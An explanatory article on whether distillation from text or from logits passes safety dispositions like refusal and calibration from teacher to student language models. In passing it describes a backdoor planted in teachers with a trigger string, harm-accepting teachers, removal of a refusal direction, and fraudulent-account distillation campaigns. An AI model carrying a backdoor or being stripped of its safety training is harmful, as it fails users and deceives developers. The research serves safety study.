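# How output imitation and logit distillation pass safety dispositions from one language model to another

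## What a copying developer can see, and what there is to copy

In knowledge distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes it as a cheap way to move skills from a large, expensive model into a small one with little loss of performance. Developers use it to make versions of their own models that run on modest hardware, and competitors can use it to catch up with them.

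Besides giving a commercial chatbot its skills, the developer has usually trained it to turn down certain requests and to hedge when it is unsure. Companies and researchers disagree on how much of this training a student picks up, which may depend on how much of the teacher the copying developer can see. Someone who rents access to a model sees the text it writes, while someone who has the model's files can also see how likely it was to write something else at each word.

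### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Gemma 4, a family of models that Google lets anyone download, has 262,000 entries according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

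pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the next position.

In an invented example, a user asks how to open a padlock without its key, and only three first tokens are possible: "You" with a logit of 4, "If" with 3 and "Sorry" with 1. At T = 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Doubling the temperature flattens these to 55%, 33% and 12%, and halving it sharpens them to 88%, 12% and 0.2%. A customer who reads the reply sees "You" and whatever follows. A developer who can read the logits also sees that the model had a 3.5% chance of starting with "Sorry", and could check how that probability changes when the user asks about a bank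 vault instead.

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces distillation to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its standard recipe. They observed that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers carry information. A classifier shown a photograph of a BMW assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a far larger one than it assigns "carrot". Those ratios reflect how the model generalises, and a bare label omits them. They therefore trained the student on the teacher's whole distribution, at a raised temperature because at T = 1 the small probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training.

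On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network trained by Hinton and colleagues made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 after ordinary training, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and most of its errors on the whole test came from a single bias value that made it answer "3" too rarely. With that bias raised, it got 98.6% of the threes right, though this somewhat overstates how well the method works because they chose the correction by looking at test performance. Still, the smaller network had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on other digits, even though its threshold for answering "3" was wrong. A digit classifier is very different from a chatbot,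 but refusal also requires both recognising a harmful request and having a threshold for acting on that recognition.

In 2016 Kim and Rush added a second way of copying language models, training students on whole sentences that the teacher had generated. In the present-day version, developers routinely sample worked reasoning from frontier models to train smaller open ones, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). Output imitation, also known as black-box, response-based or hard-label distillation, means training the student on text sampled from the teacher. Logit distillation, also known as white-box or soft-label distillation, means training the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, usually by reducing the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) calls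 logit distillation a richer signal because it exposes the full distribution over the vocabulary.

### Who holds the teacher, and what the student trains on

A developer can train on a teacher's samples or on its logits, whether or not it owns the teacher, and all four combinations occur. The terms "black-box" and "white-box" can obscure this because they suggest that outsiders copy from text and owners copy from logits.

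The copying cases that make the news involve outsiders who see only a model's text. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are the company's own figures, and the developers that American companies have accused of such campaigns have either denied wrongdoing or not responded. Such customers don't receive all the text a model generates, because its full reasoning is normally hidden. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists the content normally visible to users as final responses, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools.

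A laboratory can also copy its own model from text alone. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller models, which it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's written answers. DeepSeek had R1's weights, so it could have computed the probability R1 assigned to every token. It may have chosen text partly because any model can be trained on it, whereas matching probabilities token by token requires either that the teacher and student share a vocabulary or that someone builds a way to map one vocabulary to the other.

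Google's Gemma models are the standard example of a developer using its access to a larger model to train a smaller one on the larger model's token probabilities, rather than on its text alone. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites Google's account of training the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models this way, and Meta's similar account of its two smallest Llama 3.2 text models.

Outsiders can also get a teacher's logits when its weights are public. For *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) at BRAC University in Dhaka downloaded models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. They trained small students on both the text and the next-token probabilities of larger models from the same family. The larger Gemma model had a slightly bigger vocabulary than the smaller one, so they compared that pair's probabilities only over shared tokens.

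CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that OpenAI and others sell distillation tools to business customers, so some outsiders have permission to train on a company's outputs.

Comparing students trained by different developers does not isolate the effect of the training signal. If a rival's student, trained on API text, is less safe than a small model from the teacher's own developer, the missing logits may be the reason. But the rival also chose different prompts, probably about coding and reasoning, and may have skipped the safety training that the owner ran on its small model afterwards. An experiment has to hold the prompts and later training fixed and vary only whether the student learns from text or logits.

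### What a safety disposition is

A safety disposition is a model's tendency, held in its weights, to behave safely across a range of situations, including ones it wasn't trained on. People confuse it with three other things.

The first is protection outside the model. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee, said the leading American companies monitor for misuse in several layers, with mixed success. These external safeguards include classifiers that screen prompts, filters on the output and reviews of suspicious accounts. They run on the company's servers, and distillation doesn't copy them, with or without logits. OpenAI distinguishes them from the model's own dispositions in its example of a cyberattack, where the original model might decline to help or the safeguards around it might stop the request. Other statements make this distinction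 less clearly. Anthropic writes that models built through illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain those safeguards", and the Frontier Model Forum warns of capabilities copied without the matching safety measures. These claims are true almost by definition for external safeguards, but for dispositions they are predictions that experiments can test.

Capability is also separate from safety disposition. Two models may know equally well how to pick a lock, yet one explains it and the other declines. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, deliberately separated the two. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the same 22 short scenarios, each ending in a decision. One version learned to continue the scenarios towards accepting harm to people, and the other towards avoiding it. They then ran ManagerBench, a test in which the model manages an operation and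 must choose between its objective and a stated risk of human injury. The original model avoided the harmful option in 50.6% of cases, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, all three scored between 74.0% and 74.5%.

The same experiment shows why counting refusals is a poor way to measure a disposition. On HarmBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, the harm-accepting version complied 5.5% of the time and the harm-avoiding version 5.0%, so a test that only counted refusals would have rated them about equally safe.

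Conversely, a model can refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Sumit and colleagues planted a backdoor in their teachers, a hidden rule that made the model answer "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" whenever the meaningless string "tq" appeared in an ordinary request. Qwen teachers trained with the string at the end of the instruction refused 99.5% of the requests that contained it. They also refused 99% of requests that ended in some other odd pair of letters, but only 0.3% of the same requests with nothing added. So a single refusal, or a student that has learned to produce the refusal sentence, is very little evidence of safety until someone varies the request.

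The evidence on distillation bears mainly on six properties.

- Refusal of plainly harmful requests. The usual measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully, which papers also call attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. Teachers differ widely on it before anyone copies them: Tang and Yen measured 4.5% on HarmBench for the original Qwen3-32B and 19% for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, a French open-weight model.
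- The placing of the boundary. Many sensitive prompts have a legitimate part and a harmful part. A boundary refusal declines the harmful part and helps with the rest. A model that turns down harmless requests because they sound alarming has the opposite fault, over-refusal, and can look excellent on a test made up only of harmful prompts.
- Resistance to reworded requests. Users dress a forbidden request up as fiction, translate it or split it into steps. A model that has learned to react to particular words will fail where one that recognises the purpose holds.
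- Calibrated uncertainty. When a calibrated model is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time, and it says so or declines when it does not know. Google DeepMind put examples of hedging and refusal into Gemma 4's training data to reduce invented facts, and reports better factuality scores with no cost elsewhere.
- Reasoning from a written policy. Some developers train a model to recall written safety rules and think them through before it answers, an approach known as deliberative alignment. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), students taught by different reasoning models ended up at different levels of safety, and those levels did not simply follow the teacher's size or capability.
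- The absence of a dangerous capability. This is a gap in the model and only loosely a disposition, but developers rely on it when they keep certain knowledge out of training. It can also fail in its own way. OpenAI notes that a student trained on many harmless coding and defensive-security answers may acquire skills that also serve an attacker.

### Why benchmark scores do not settle the matter

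Most distillation research reports how much of the teacher's benchmark score the student kept. Readers then infer that the student also kept the teacher's other properties, such as which requests it refuses. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, objects that the experiment establishes only that the two models' benchmark scores are similar. Wang calls distillation a "lossy projection" because training matches a few of the teacher's many observable properties on one particular set of prompts, and the rest can change.

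The remedy is to measure the drift directly. The experimenter picks a property and an observable proxy for it, collects prompts on which the property matters, and averages the difference in the proxy between teacher and student over those prompts. The result depends mostly on the choice of prompts. For refusals, the prompts have to lie near the boundary between refusal and compliance, since ordinary requests for help would show no difference.

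Logits let the student train on the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position instead of one sampled token, but they don't widen the set of prompts. A teacher's probabilities on algebra problems, however precise, contain no direct record of how it would respond to a request for malware.

Wang's argument is a point of logic and does not show that any particular student has lost anything. The supporting evidence comes from many parts of the field, and the accompanying checklist of 50 papers is, as Wang says, not a systematic review. MetaCompress, a method for testing distilled models of program code, found that in as many as 62% of cases there were behavioural differences that accuracy scores had missed. Tang and Yen give an even clearer example. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on the answers of the harm-avoiding teacher and one on those of the harm-accepting teacher.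 The copies scored 56.0% and 57.9% on exam questions held back from training, but they avoided harm in 58.7% and 31.0% of cases on ManagerBench, a difference that the exam scores did not reveal.

Wang also discusses several objections, two of which concern safety. The first is that outsiders cannot do the full accounting for a closed teacher, because they cannot see most of its properties. Wang replies that repeated sampling and prompts near the refusal boundary still reveal a good deal, and that researchers can state what they were unable to measure. The second is that a student can differ from its teacher without being worse. A student that refuses fewer harmless requests than its teacher, for example, has improved. Any report of a "safety loss" therefore has to give the direction of the change and the kind of prompt on which it appeared.

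### What would count as inheritance

Like matching scores, a low harmful-compliance rate on its own cannot show that a student inherited its teacher's caution. The student may already have been cautious, since most students in these experiments are chat models that have had their own safety training. The student therefore needs to be compared with itself before distillation, and with a copy of the same starting model distilled from an unsafe teacher using the same prompts and settings. Both comparisons need test prompts that were not used in training, because otherwise they may only measure how well the student memorised its training examples. The invented harmful-compliance rates below show how these comparisons change the interpretation of the student's rate.

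| Before distillation | After a safe teacher | After an unsafe teacher | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 45% | The student took on each teacher's disposition |
| 30% | 30% | 45% | The unsafe tendency passed; the safe teacher's student kept what it had |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | Something common to both runs, such as the data, produced the caution |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | Distillation wore away the student's own safety training |

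*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a case like the one in the last row, in which distillation on harmless instruction data can erode the refusals of students that already had safety training. The main cause was the format of the student's training text. Chat models normally receive their input inside a template, which uses markers to separate the user's words from the model's. Training the student with that template consistently reduced its safety, while using the template only on the teacher's side did little harm. An observer who hadn't measured the student's safety before distillation could easily blame the teacher for a problem caused by the formatting.

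Tang and Yen come closest to the first row. Their teachers answered science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and the training text contained no harmful requests or refusals. With teachers made from Qwen3-32B, all three student models moved in the expected directions. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than they had before distillation, and students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided it less often than students of the unmodified teacher. The effect was weaker with teachers made from the Mistral model, and it nearly vanished for one student, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

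On HarmBench and a similar test of harmful requests, the students showed no consistent order by teacher. Tang and Yen take this as a sign that the transfer favours the disposition they had targeted. A simpler explanation is that their teachers did not differ on those tests, so the students had no difference to inherit. The result therefore leaves open whether plain refusal can pass from teacher to student. Testing that requires teachers that differ in refusal, and *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) creates a series of them. Refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in their internal activations, and subtracting more of it makes a teacher less cautious. On 100 harmful prompts, safety dropped sharply in the Llama pair between two neighbouring settings, whereas transfer in the Qwen pair was higher and rose smoothly. A graded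 series is more convincing than a single pair of teachers, because an accident of one training run is unlikely to produce a whole curve.

Even when a study includes an unsafe twin, the student may learn the behaviour from examples in the training data rather than from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues checked for this by training a student without a teacher. It trained on the same 3,000 prompts, with human-written answers to the clean ones and the fixed refusal on the 150 that carried the trigger. They scored each model by how much more often it refused on the exact trigger than on similar strings. With the trigger at the end of the prompt, Llama students scored 0.91 with a teacher and 0.89 without, and Gemma students scored 0.81 and 0.77. In those two families, almost all the apparent inheritance came from the 150 triggered examples. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion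 parameters, depended on its teacher, scoring 0.51 with one and 0.01 without.

These controls require extensive access to the teacher model. A researcher can retrain an open-weight model to be unsafe, then distil from both the original and the retrained version. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do that to Claude or GPT, so the careful tests use small open models, and claims about students of large commercial models rest on weaker comparisons.

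## What sampled text and full probabilities teach a student

In the simplest case, output imitation and logit distillation train a student towards the same behaviour, but sampled text gives a noisier signal, so the student needs more answers to learn from. The differences are usually larger in practice. Developers collect the teacher's most likely answer instead of a random one and discard some answers, and the student later has to continue sentences that it started badly itself.

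### The two losses

A developer trains a model by choosing a loss, a number that falls as the model improves, and adjusting the weights in whichever direction lowers it. Take a single position in a text, and write p for the teacher's probabilities over the next token and q for the student's. In output imitation the developer has only the one token y that the teacher wrote, so the loss is the cross-entropy on that token:

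text loss = −log q(y)

In logit distillation the developer has all of p and can use the KL divergence from teacher to student:

KL loss = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero only if q equals p. Computing both distributions at a temperature T above 1 shrinks the gradients by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by T² when they mix it with an ordinary loss on correct labels.

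The gradient of a loss tells the developer how much the loss would change if each of the student's logits went up slightly. For a softmax output at temperature 1, both gradients are very simple. For token i they are:

text gradient = qᵢ − 1[i = y]

KL gradient = qᵢ − pᵢ

The term 1[i = y] is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, so its values form a one-hot vector. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the logit and a positive one lowers it.

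If the developer samples the teacher at temperature 1, token i appears with probability pᵢ. The average of the one-hot vector over many samples is therefore p, and the average text gradient is exactly the KL gradient. The same is true of whole answers that the teacher wrote, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) makes the equivalent point about measuring the divergence between two models. An estimate from sampled tokens alone has the same expected value as a sum over the full vocabulary, but it varies much more from one sample to the next.

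### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for something harmful. For simplicity, assume the first token determines whether the model refuses, answers cautiously by helping only with the harmless part, or fully complies. The teacher gives these options probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Before training, the student gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

| What the student trains on | Refuse | Caution | Comply |
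|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's full probabilities | −0.30 | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| A sampled refusal (90% of samples) | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| A sampled cautious answer (9%) | +0.60 | −0.70 | +0.10 |
| A sampled compliance (1%) | +0.60 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Weighted average of the samples | −0.30 | +0.21 | +0.09 |

With full probabilities, every training step raises the logit for refusing and lowers the other two. Training on samples does roughly the same in nine steps out of ten, but overshoots. A rare compliant answer pushes the student towards compliance ten times as hard as the KL gradient pushes it away. These errors cancel out over enough samples. The standard deviation of a single sample's gradient for the refusal logit is 0.30, as large as the correct gradient, and averaging 100 samples reduces it to 0.03.

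Rare behaviour takes even more samples to show up. The chance of never seeing the 1% option in n samples is 0.99ⁿ, which only drops below 5% at n = 299. A developer with the logits can read that 1% from a single pass through the model. Developers who have only text don't usually ask the same question 299 times, but they might ask thousands of similar questions once each. If the teacher complies with about 1% of them, 10,000 questions would yield around 100 compliant answers. The student uses the same weights for every answer, so it can learn the overall rate. It would still be hard to tell from the text which questions the teacher was close to answering.

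Raising the temperature changes the relative strength of the corrections. At T = 2 the teacher's probabilities become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, and the student's 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The downward push on compliance was less than half as strong as the push on caution at T = 1, but is slightly stronger than it at T = 2. The developer can use the logits to recompute the whole distribution at any temperature. With only text, the developer has to sample the teacher at a different temperature, which changes the behaviour the student copies.

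### How much faster full probabilities work

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how many samples a student needs in the worst case. Their teacher is a table, with |S| possible inputs and |A| possible answers to each, and they measure error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, averaged over inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, the best achievable error after n samples is:

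- √(|S||A| / n) if the student sees only the sampled answer;
- |S||A| / n if it also sees the probability the teacher gave to that answer;
- |S| / n if it sees the probabilities of all answers.

To cut its error to a tenth, a student that sees only text needs 100 times as many samples, while one that sees full probabilities needs ten times as many. With full probabilities, the error formula also no longer depends on the number of possible answers, which matters for language models because their vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Unlike a table, however, a language model learns about many inputs at once.

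In the middle case, an obvious loss, which weights each sampled token's cross-entropy by the teacher's probability for it, teaches the student the wrong probabilities. Zhao and Zhu prove that, however much data the student gets, it ends up with the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. In the worked example, it would refuse 99% of the time instead of 90%, and comply about once in 8,000 answers instead of once in 100. A loss based on squared differences between log-probabilities avoids this problem.

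In theory, when the teacher almost always gives the same answer to each input, the error with sampled answers alone can fall in proportion to 1/n, about as fast as with full probabilities. If the teacher refuses an openly malicious request 999 times in 1,000, a developer should therefore lose little by training on the text of those refusals. Logits should help most on prompts near the refusal boundary, where the teacher might either refuse or comply. This is an inference from the mathematics, and Zhao and Zhu did not test it.

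*Distilling Double Descent* (2021) offers another reason why text might be enough. It argues that, for classifiers, a teacher's labels alone can work as well as its probabilities if it labels enough new examples. The argument relies on the labels preserving the margins between classes, which they do when the teacher picks the likeliest class. That is enough for a classifier, because only its top choice counts, but a label for a chatbot's likeliest behaviour doesn't record how often it refuses.

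### When the two methods stop sharing a target

The equivalence depends on sampling from the teacher's full distribution at temperature 1. Zhan and colleagues generated their texts that way to avoid bias. Many people sample differently because somewhat more predictable text is usually better.

Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it always takes the most likely token. Suppose a teacher complies with a certain request 55% of the time and refuses otherwise. It will comply every time under greedy decoding, and a student trained on that output learns to do the same. In the worked example, greedy decoding would raise the refusal rate from 90% to 100%. Greedy text can therefore make a student more or less cautious than its teacher, depending on whether the teacher usually refuses or usually complies. Collecting more answers to the same request doesn't help because they are all identical.

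Milder settings have a weaker effect. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a teacher that refuses 90% of the time appears to refuse 99% of the time. Top-p sampling, another common setting, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total and discards the rest. With a total of 95%, the teacher in the example would refuse 91% of the time and answer cautiously 9% of the time, and its 1% of compliance would never appear in the text.

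Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, trained students on the teacher's most likely output. They wanted a small translation model to match a large one over whole sentences, not just word by word. Doing that exactly would require a sum over every possible sentence, so they used beam search, which extends several candidate sentences in parallel and returns the one with the highest score. They then trained the student on that sentence as if it were the correct translation. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) notes that this amounts to distillation over sentences with the temperature taken to zero.

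Training on the teacher's chosen sentences worked better than matching its probabilities. On English to German, the mid-sized student scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, when it translated greedily after ordinary training. Adding the teacher's word-by-word probabilities raised the score to 15.4, and training on the teacher's sentences raised it to 18.9, above the teacher's own greedy score of 17.7. But the student then concentrated its probability much more than the teacher did. Its greedy translation took up 16.9% of its total probability on average, compared with 1.3% for the teacher and 0.9% for the student after ordinary training. It also became much worse at predicting the human translations in the test set, and its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose from 8.2 to 22.7. This is a good trade for translation, but a chatbot trained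 this way would express more confidence in its answers than its teacher did, and a safety-minded developer wants to preserve calibrated uncertainty.

Filtering also changes what the student learns. A developer collecting responses to train a useful assistant will probably delete the refusals. If the teacher in the worked example responds to many similar harmful prompts and the developer deletes every refusal, 90% of the remaining responses are cautious and 10% comply. The student then learns never to refuse and to comply ten times as often as the teacher did. Training on logits offers some protection, because the teacher's first-token probabilities still put 90% on refusing even if the developer keeps only the prompts that the teacher happened to answer. It doesn't help if the developer leaves out sensitive prompts altogether.

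Filtering can improve a student too. In another experiment, Kim and Rush had the teacher produce 35 candidate translations for each sentence and kept the one closest to the human version. When they fine-tuned a model of the teacher's size on these, its score with greedy decoding rose from 17.7 to 19.6. The teacher had supplied all the text, but choosing among the candidates added information from the human translations. Filtering a chatbot's answers for safety could presumably make a student more cautious in the same way.

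Logit distillation also loses its exact target when the two models have different vocabularies. If the teacher treats "cannot" as one token and the student splits it into "can" and "not", the teacher's probability for "cannot" matches no single entry in the student's distribution, and any mapping the developer builds is only approximate. Zhan and colleagues point out that the probability of a complete text avoids this problem because each model can score the text in its own tokens, but that gives one number for a whole answer instead of a distribution at each position.

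### Errors that build up over an answer

In the methods described so far, the student learns to predict the next token of text it didn't generate, but when people use it, it has to continue its own text. Training on text the student didn't generate is called off-policy, whether the text comes from the teacher or a fixed dataset, and whether the student learns from tokens or probabilities.

In the worked example, the teacher starts to comply with the harmful request in only 1% of its answers, so very little of the training text shows what comes after such a start. The student begins training with a 10% chance of starting that way. Until training lowers that chance, the student often has to continue from an opening it has learned almost nothing about, and whatever it writes next takes it further from the training text. Even small errors add up over a long answer. If a student has a 1% chance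 of going off course at each token, it has about an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 200 tokens.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) borrowed a solution from robotics in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer to each prompt, the teacher computes its probabilities for every position in that answer, and the student trains to match them. The student therefore gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes. After a bad start such as "Sure, first you", it learns to stop and decline if the teacher would do so at that point, or to carry on if the teacher tends to do that.

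Their general method mixes the two kinds of text in any proportion. They tested it on T5, a model family now several generations old, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. When the student wrote all the text, the average improvement over the starting student was 2.1 times as large as with the usual distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. The students had already had ordinary fine-tuning, which they needed because a teacher's feedback on incoherent text is not very useful.

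On-policy distillation requires more access than any method discussed so far. The teacher has to score text it didn't write, so saved answers aren't enough, and neither is a service that returns only text. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method is also slow, because the student has to keep generating new answers during training.

### Forward and reverse KL

The KL loss above weights each difference by the teacher's probability, and its usual name is forward KL. Swapping the two distributions gives reverse KL:

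reverse KL loss = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. A small student usually can't, and the choice between them then determines how it differs from the teacher. Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to tokens the teacher often chooses, so the student spreads its probability widely, including to tokens the teacher would hardly ever choose. Agarwal and colleagues link this to made-up facts and poor text. Reverse KL heavily penalises a student for favouring tokens the teacher hardly ever chooses, so the student tends to settle on a few of the teacher's most likely options and neglect the others.

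In the worked example, the student's excess probability on compliance produces a gradient of 0.09 under forward KL and about 0.20 under reverse KL. This makes reverse KL look attractive for safety, because it suppresses answers the teacher rarely gives, and a well-behaved teacher rarely gives harmful ones. But it can also reduce variety. If a teacher answers a delicate question sometimes with a short refusal and sometimes with careful partial help, a student trained with reverse KL may keep only one of these responses, and not necessarily the more useful one.

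Reverse KL suits on-policy training because it is an average over what the student writes. A developer who estimates it from the teacher's saved text has to reweight every sample by how much more likely the student was than the teacher to write it. When Zhan and colleagues tried this, their estimates ranged from almost zero to about 100 billion. Some were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. A developer with full probabilities can avoid reweighting by computing reverse KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of a fixed text, but then the student again gets no practice with its own mistakes.

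Neither forward nor reverse KL has consistently given better results. In *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) compared ten off-policy losses for training a small GPT-2 student to follow instructions. The student's average score for overlap with reference answers was 16.7 with forward KL and 18.9 with reverse KL, against 23.0 for the teacher. But forward KL did better when they distilled one of Google's Gemma models from 7 billion parameters to 2 billion using only 1,000 samples. On school mathematics problems, the forward KL student got 24% right and the reverse KL student got none right. Students trained with narrowing losses such as reverse KL often wrote very long chains of reasoning without reaching an answer, and Kim and colleagues suspect that these students had settled on a bad pattern early. Agarwal and colleagues also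 found that the best choice depends on the task.

### When more signal misleads the student

A student trained on a teacher's logits may do worse than one trained on its text, because much of the distribution is noise and a small student may be unable to imitate a large teacher.

At any given position, a language model gives nearly every token in its vocabulary a very low probability. Kim and colleagues found that only 0.0023% of a GPT-2 teacher's probabilities over 16 texts were above 0.01, which is roughly one token per position in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Zhan and colleagues measured how much each token contributed to the divergence between larger teachers and their students. Common tokens such as "the" and the comma didn't stand out when they counted only the likeliest tokens at each position, but contributed far more than their share when they counted the full vocabulary, even at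 positions where neither model was likely to write them. Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that models give common words a little probability everywhere, regardless of context. Much of a student's training on the full distribution would then go toward copying this tendency.

Kim and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the tail, arguing that the logits of unlikely tokens contain real knowledge and that the student should match logits directly. The softmax hides this knowledge, they argue, by giving all those tokens probabilities close to zero. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues had already suggested that very low logits might be noise, since the teacher's training hardly constrained them, or might be informative, and that the question had to be settled by experiment. When their student was very small, moderate temperatures worked best, which suggested that it learned better by ignoring the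 lowest logits.

Kim and colleagues' results fit that suggestion better than their argument does. When they made the GPT-2 student match every logit with equal weight, its average score was 8.6, about half of what plain forward KL achieved. When they weighted each logit by the student's current probability for that token, the score rose to 20.4. The best version of their own method, at 20.7, also concentrated on tokens to which the student already gave high probability. The tail may contain some knowledge, but a student trained to give it equal weight does badly. A developer who saves only the top few logits at each position, usually to save storage, also discards most of the noise. A 1% chance of complying with a harmful request would normally survive that cut, because 1% is large compared with the probabilities in the tail.

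The gap between teacher and student is a harder problem. Zhan and colleagues had students write several solutions to each problem and found that the reverse KL loss was often no lower for correct solutions than for wrong ones. With Gemma teachers on mathematics, the wrong solution had the lower loss on roughly a quarter of the problems. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this happened on 66% of questions from a difficult knowledge test. Larger teachers were only slightly better, and sometimes worse. A teacher that writes excellent solutions may still be unreliable at scoring a weaker model's attempts, and on-policy distillation depends entirely on those scores.

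Logits helped only slightly in the same experiments. On one set of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma student's score rose from 41.3% to 48.5% with ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, 48.2% with forward KL and 49.5% with on-policy reverse KL. The Qwen student's score fell with all three methods, from 52.6% to between 46.0% and 50.2%.

Zhan and colleagues then deliberately made the problem worse by retraining teachers with reinforcement learning to keep answering correctly while diverging as far as possible from a small model that stood in for the student. The Gemma teacher remained as accurate as before, at 64.9% compared with 63.9%, but the accuracy of a student distilled from it fell from 41.3% to 16.5%. When the teacher was instead trained to move closer to the small model, the student reached 52.3%. The students whose accuracy collapsed often stated wrong facts confidently,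 or reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the confidence came from the teacher, whose earlier training had rewarded guessing. If so, the teacher passed on poor calibration through its probabilities, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

One response is to have the student copy the change that fine-tuning made to the teacher, rather than match the teacher exactly. In *Delta Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Cao, Kang and colleagues (2025) multiply the original student's probabilities by the ratio of the teacher's probabilities after fine-tuning to those before. For example, if fine-tuning raised a teacher's chance of refusing some request from 10% to 90%, it would multiply the odds of refusal by 81. Applying that factor in full to the odds for a student that originally refused 5% of the time would give a target of 81%.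 This is appealing for safety because developers add most refusal behaviour during fine-tuning. So far, Cao and colleagues have tested the method only on the quality of ordinary answers, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, and they describe the work as in progress. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities from before fine-tuning, which companies that sell access to a finished model don't normally provide.

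### Prompts that never came up

Neither loss has a term for prompts the developer didn't use. In Zhao and Zhu's table, a student that learns from sampled answers copies the frequencies it saw for each input in the training data. Its answer to any other input is arbitrary, because every possible answer gives the same loss. Full probabilities reduce the error only on inputs that appear in training.

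A real student responds to new prompts by drawing on its earlier training and whatever it has generalised from the teacher, rather than answering at random. The teacher's small probabilities may help it generalise. In a harsher version of their experiment without 3s, Hinton and colleagues distilled a digit classifier only on images of 7s and 8s. Its error rate on a test of all ten digits was 47.3%, but this fell to 13.2% after they lowered its bias towards answering "7" and "8". Similarly, the small probability a teacher gives to refusing an innocent chemistry question could conceivably teach a student something about dangerous ones. But a developer would still need some harmful prompts to check whether the student's threshold for refusing was right.

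## What a student inherits from sampled answers alone

American AI companies say that models copied from their chatbots without permission will probably be less safe than the originals. Researchers have tested a version of this claim on small open models. In most experiments the student became less safe, but often for reasons that had little to do with which teacher wrote its training text.

### What the companies predict

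Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum published warnings of varying strength on 23 February 2026. Anthropic calls it unlikely that copies keep the original's safeguards, but also says outright that they "lack necessary safeguards". The Forum is generally cautious, but makes a stronger claim about coding, writing that distilled models have "learned little, if any, of the safety training" of their sources. This claim concerns dispositions, because safety training changes a model's weights. In November 2026, OpenAI made the weaker claim that a second model can learn advanced capabilities without inheriting the safeguards.

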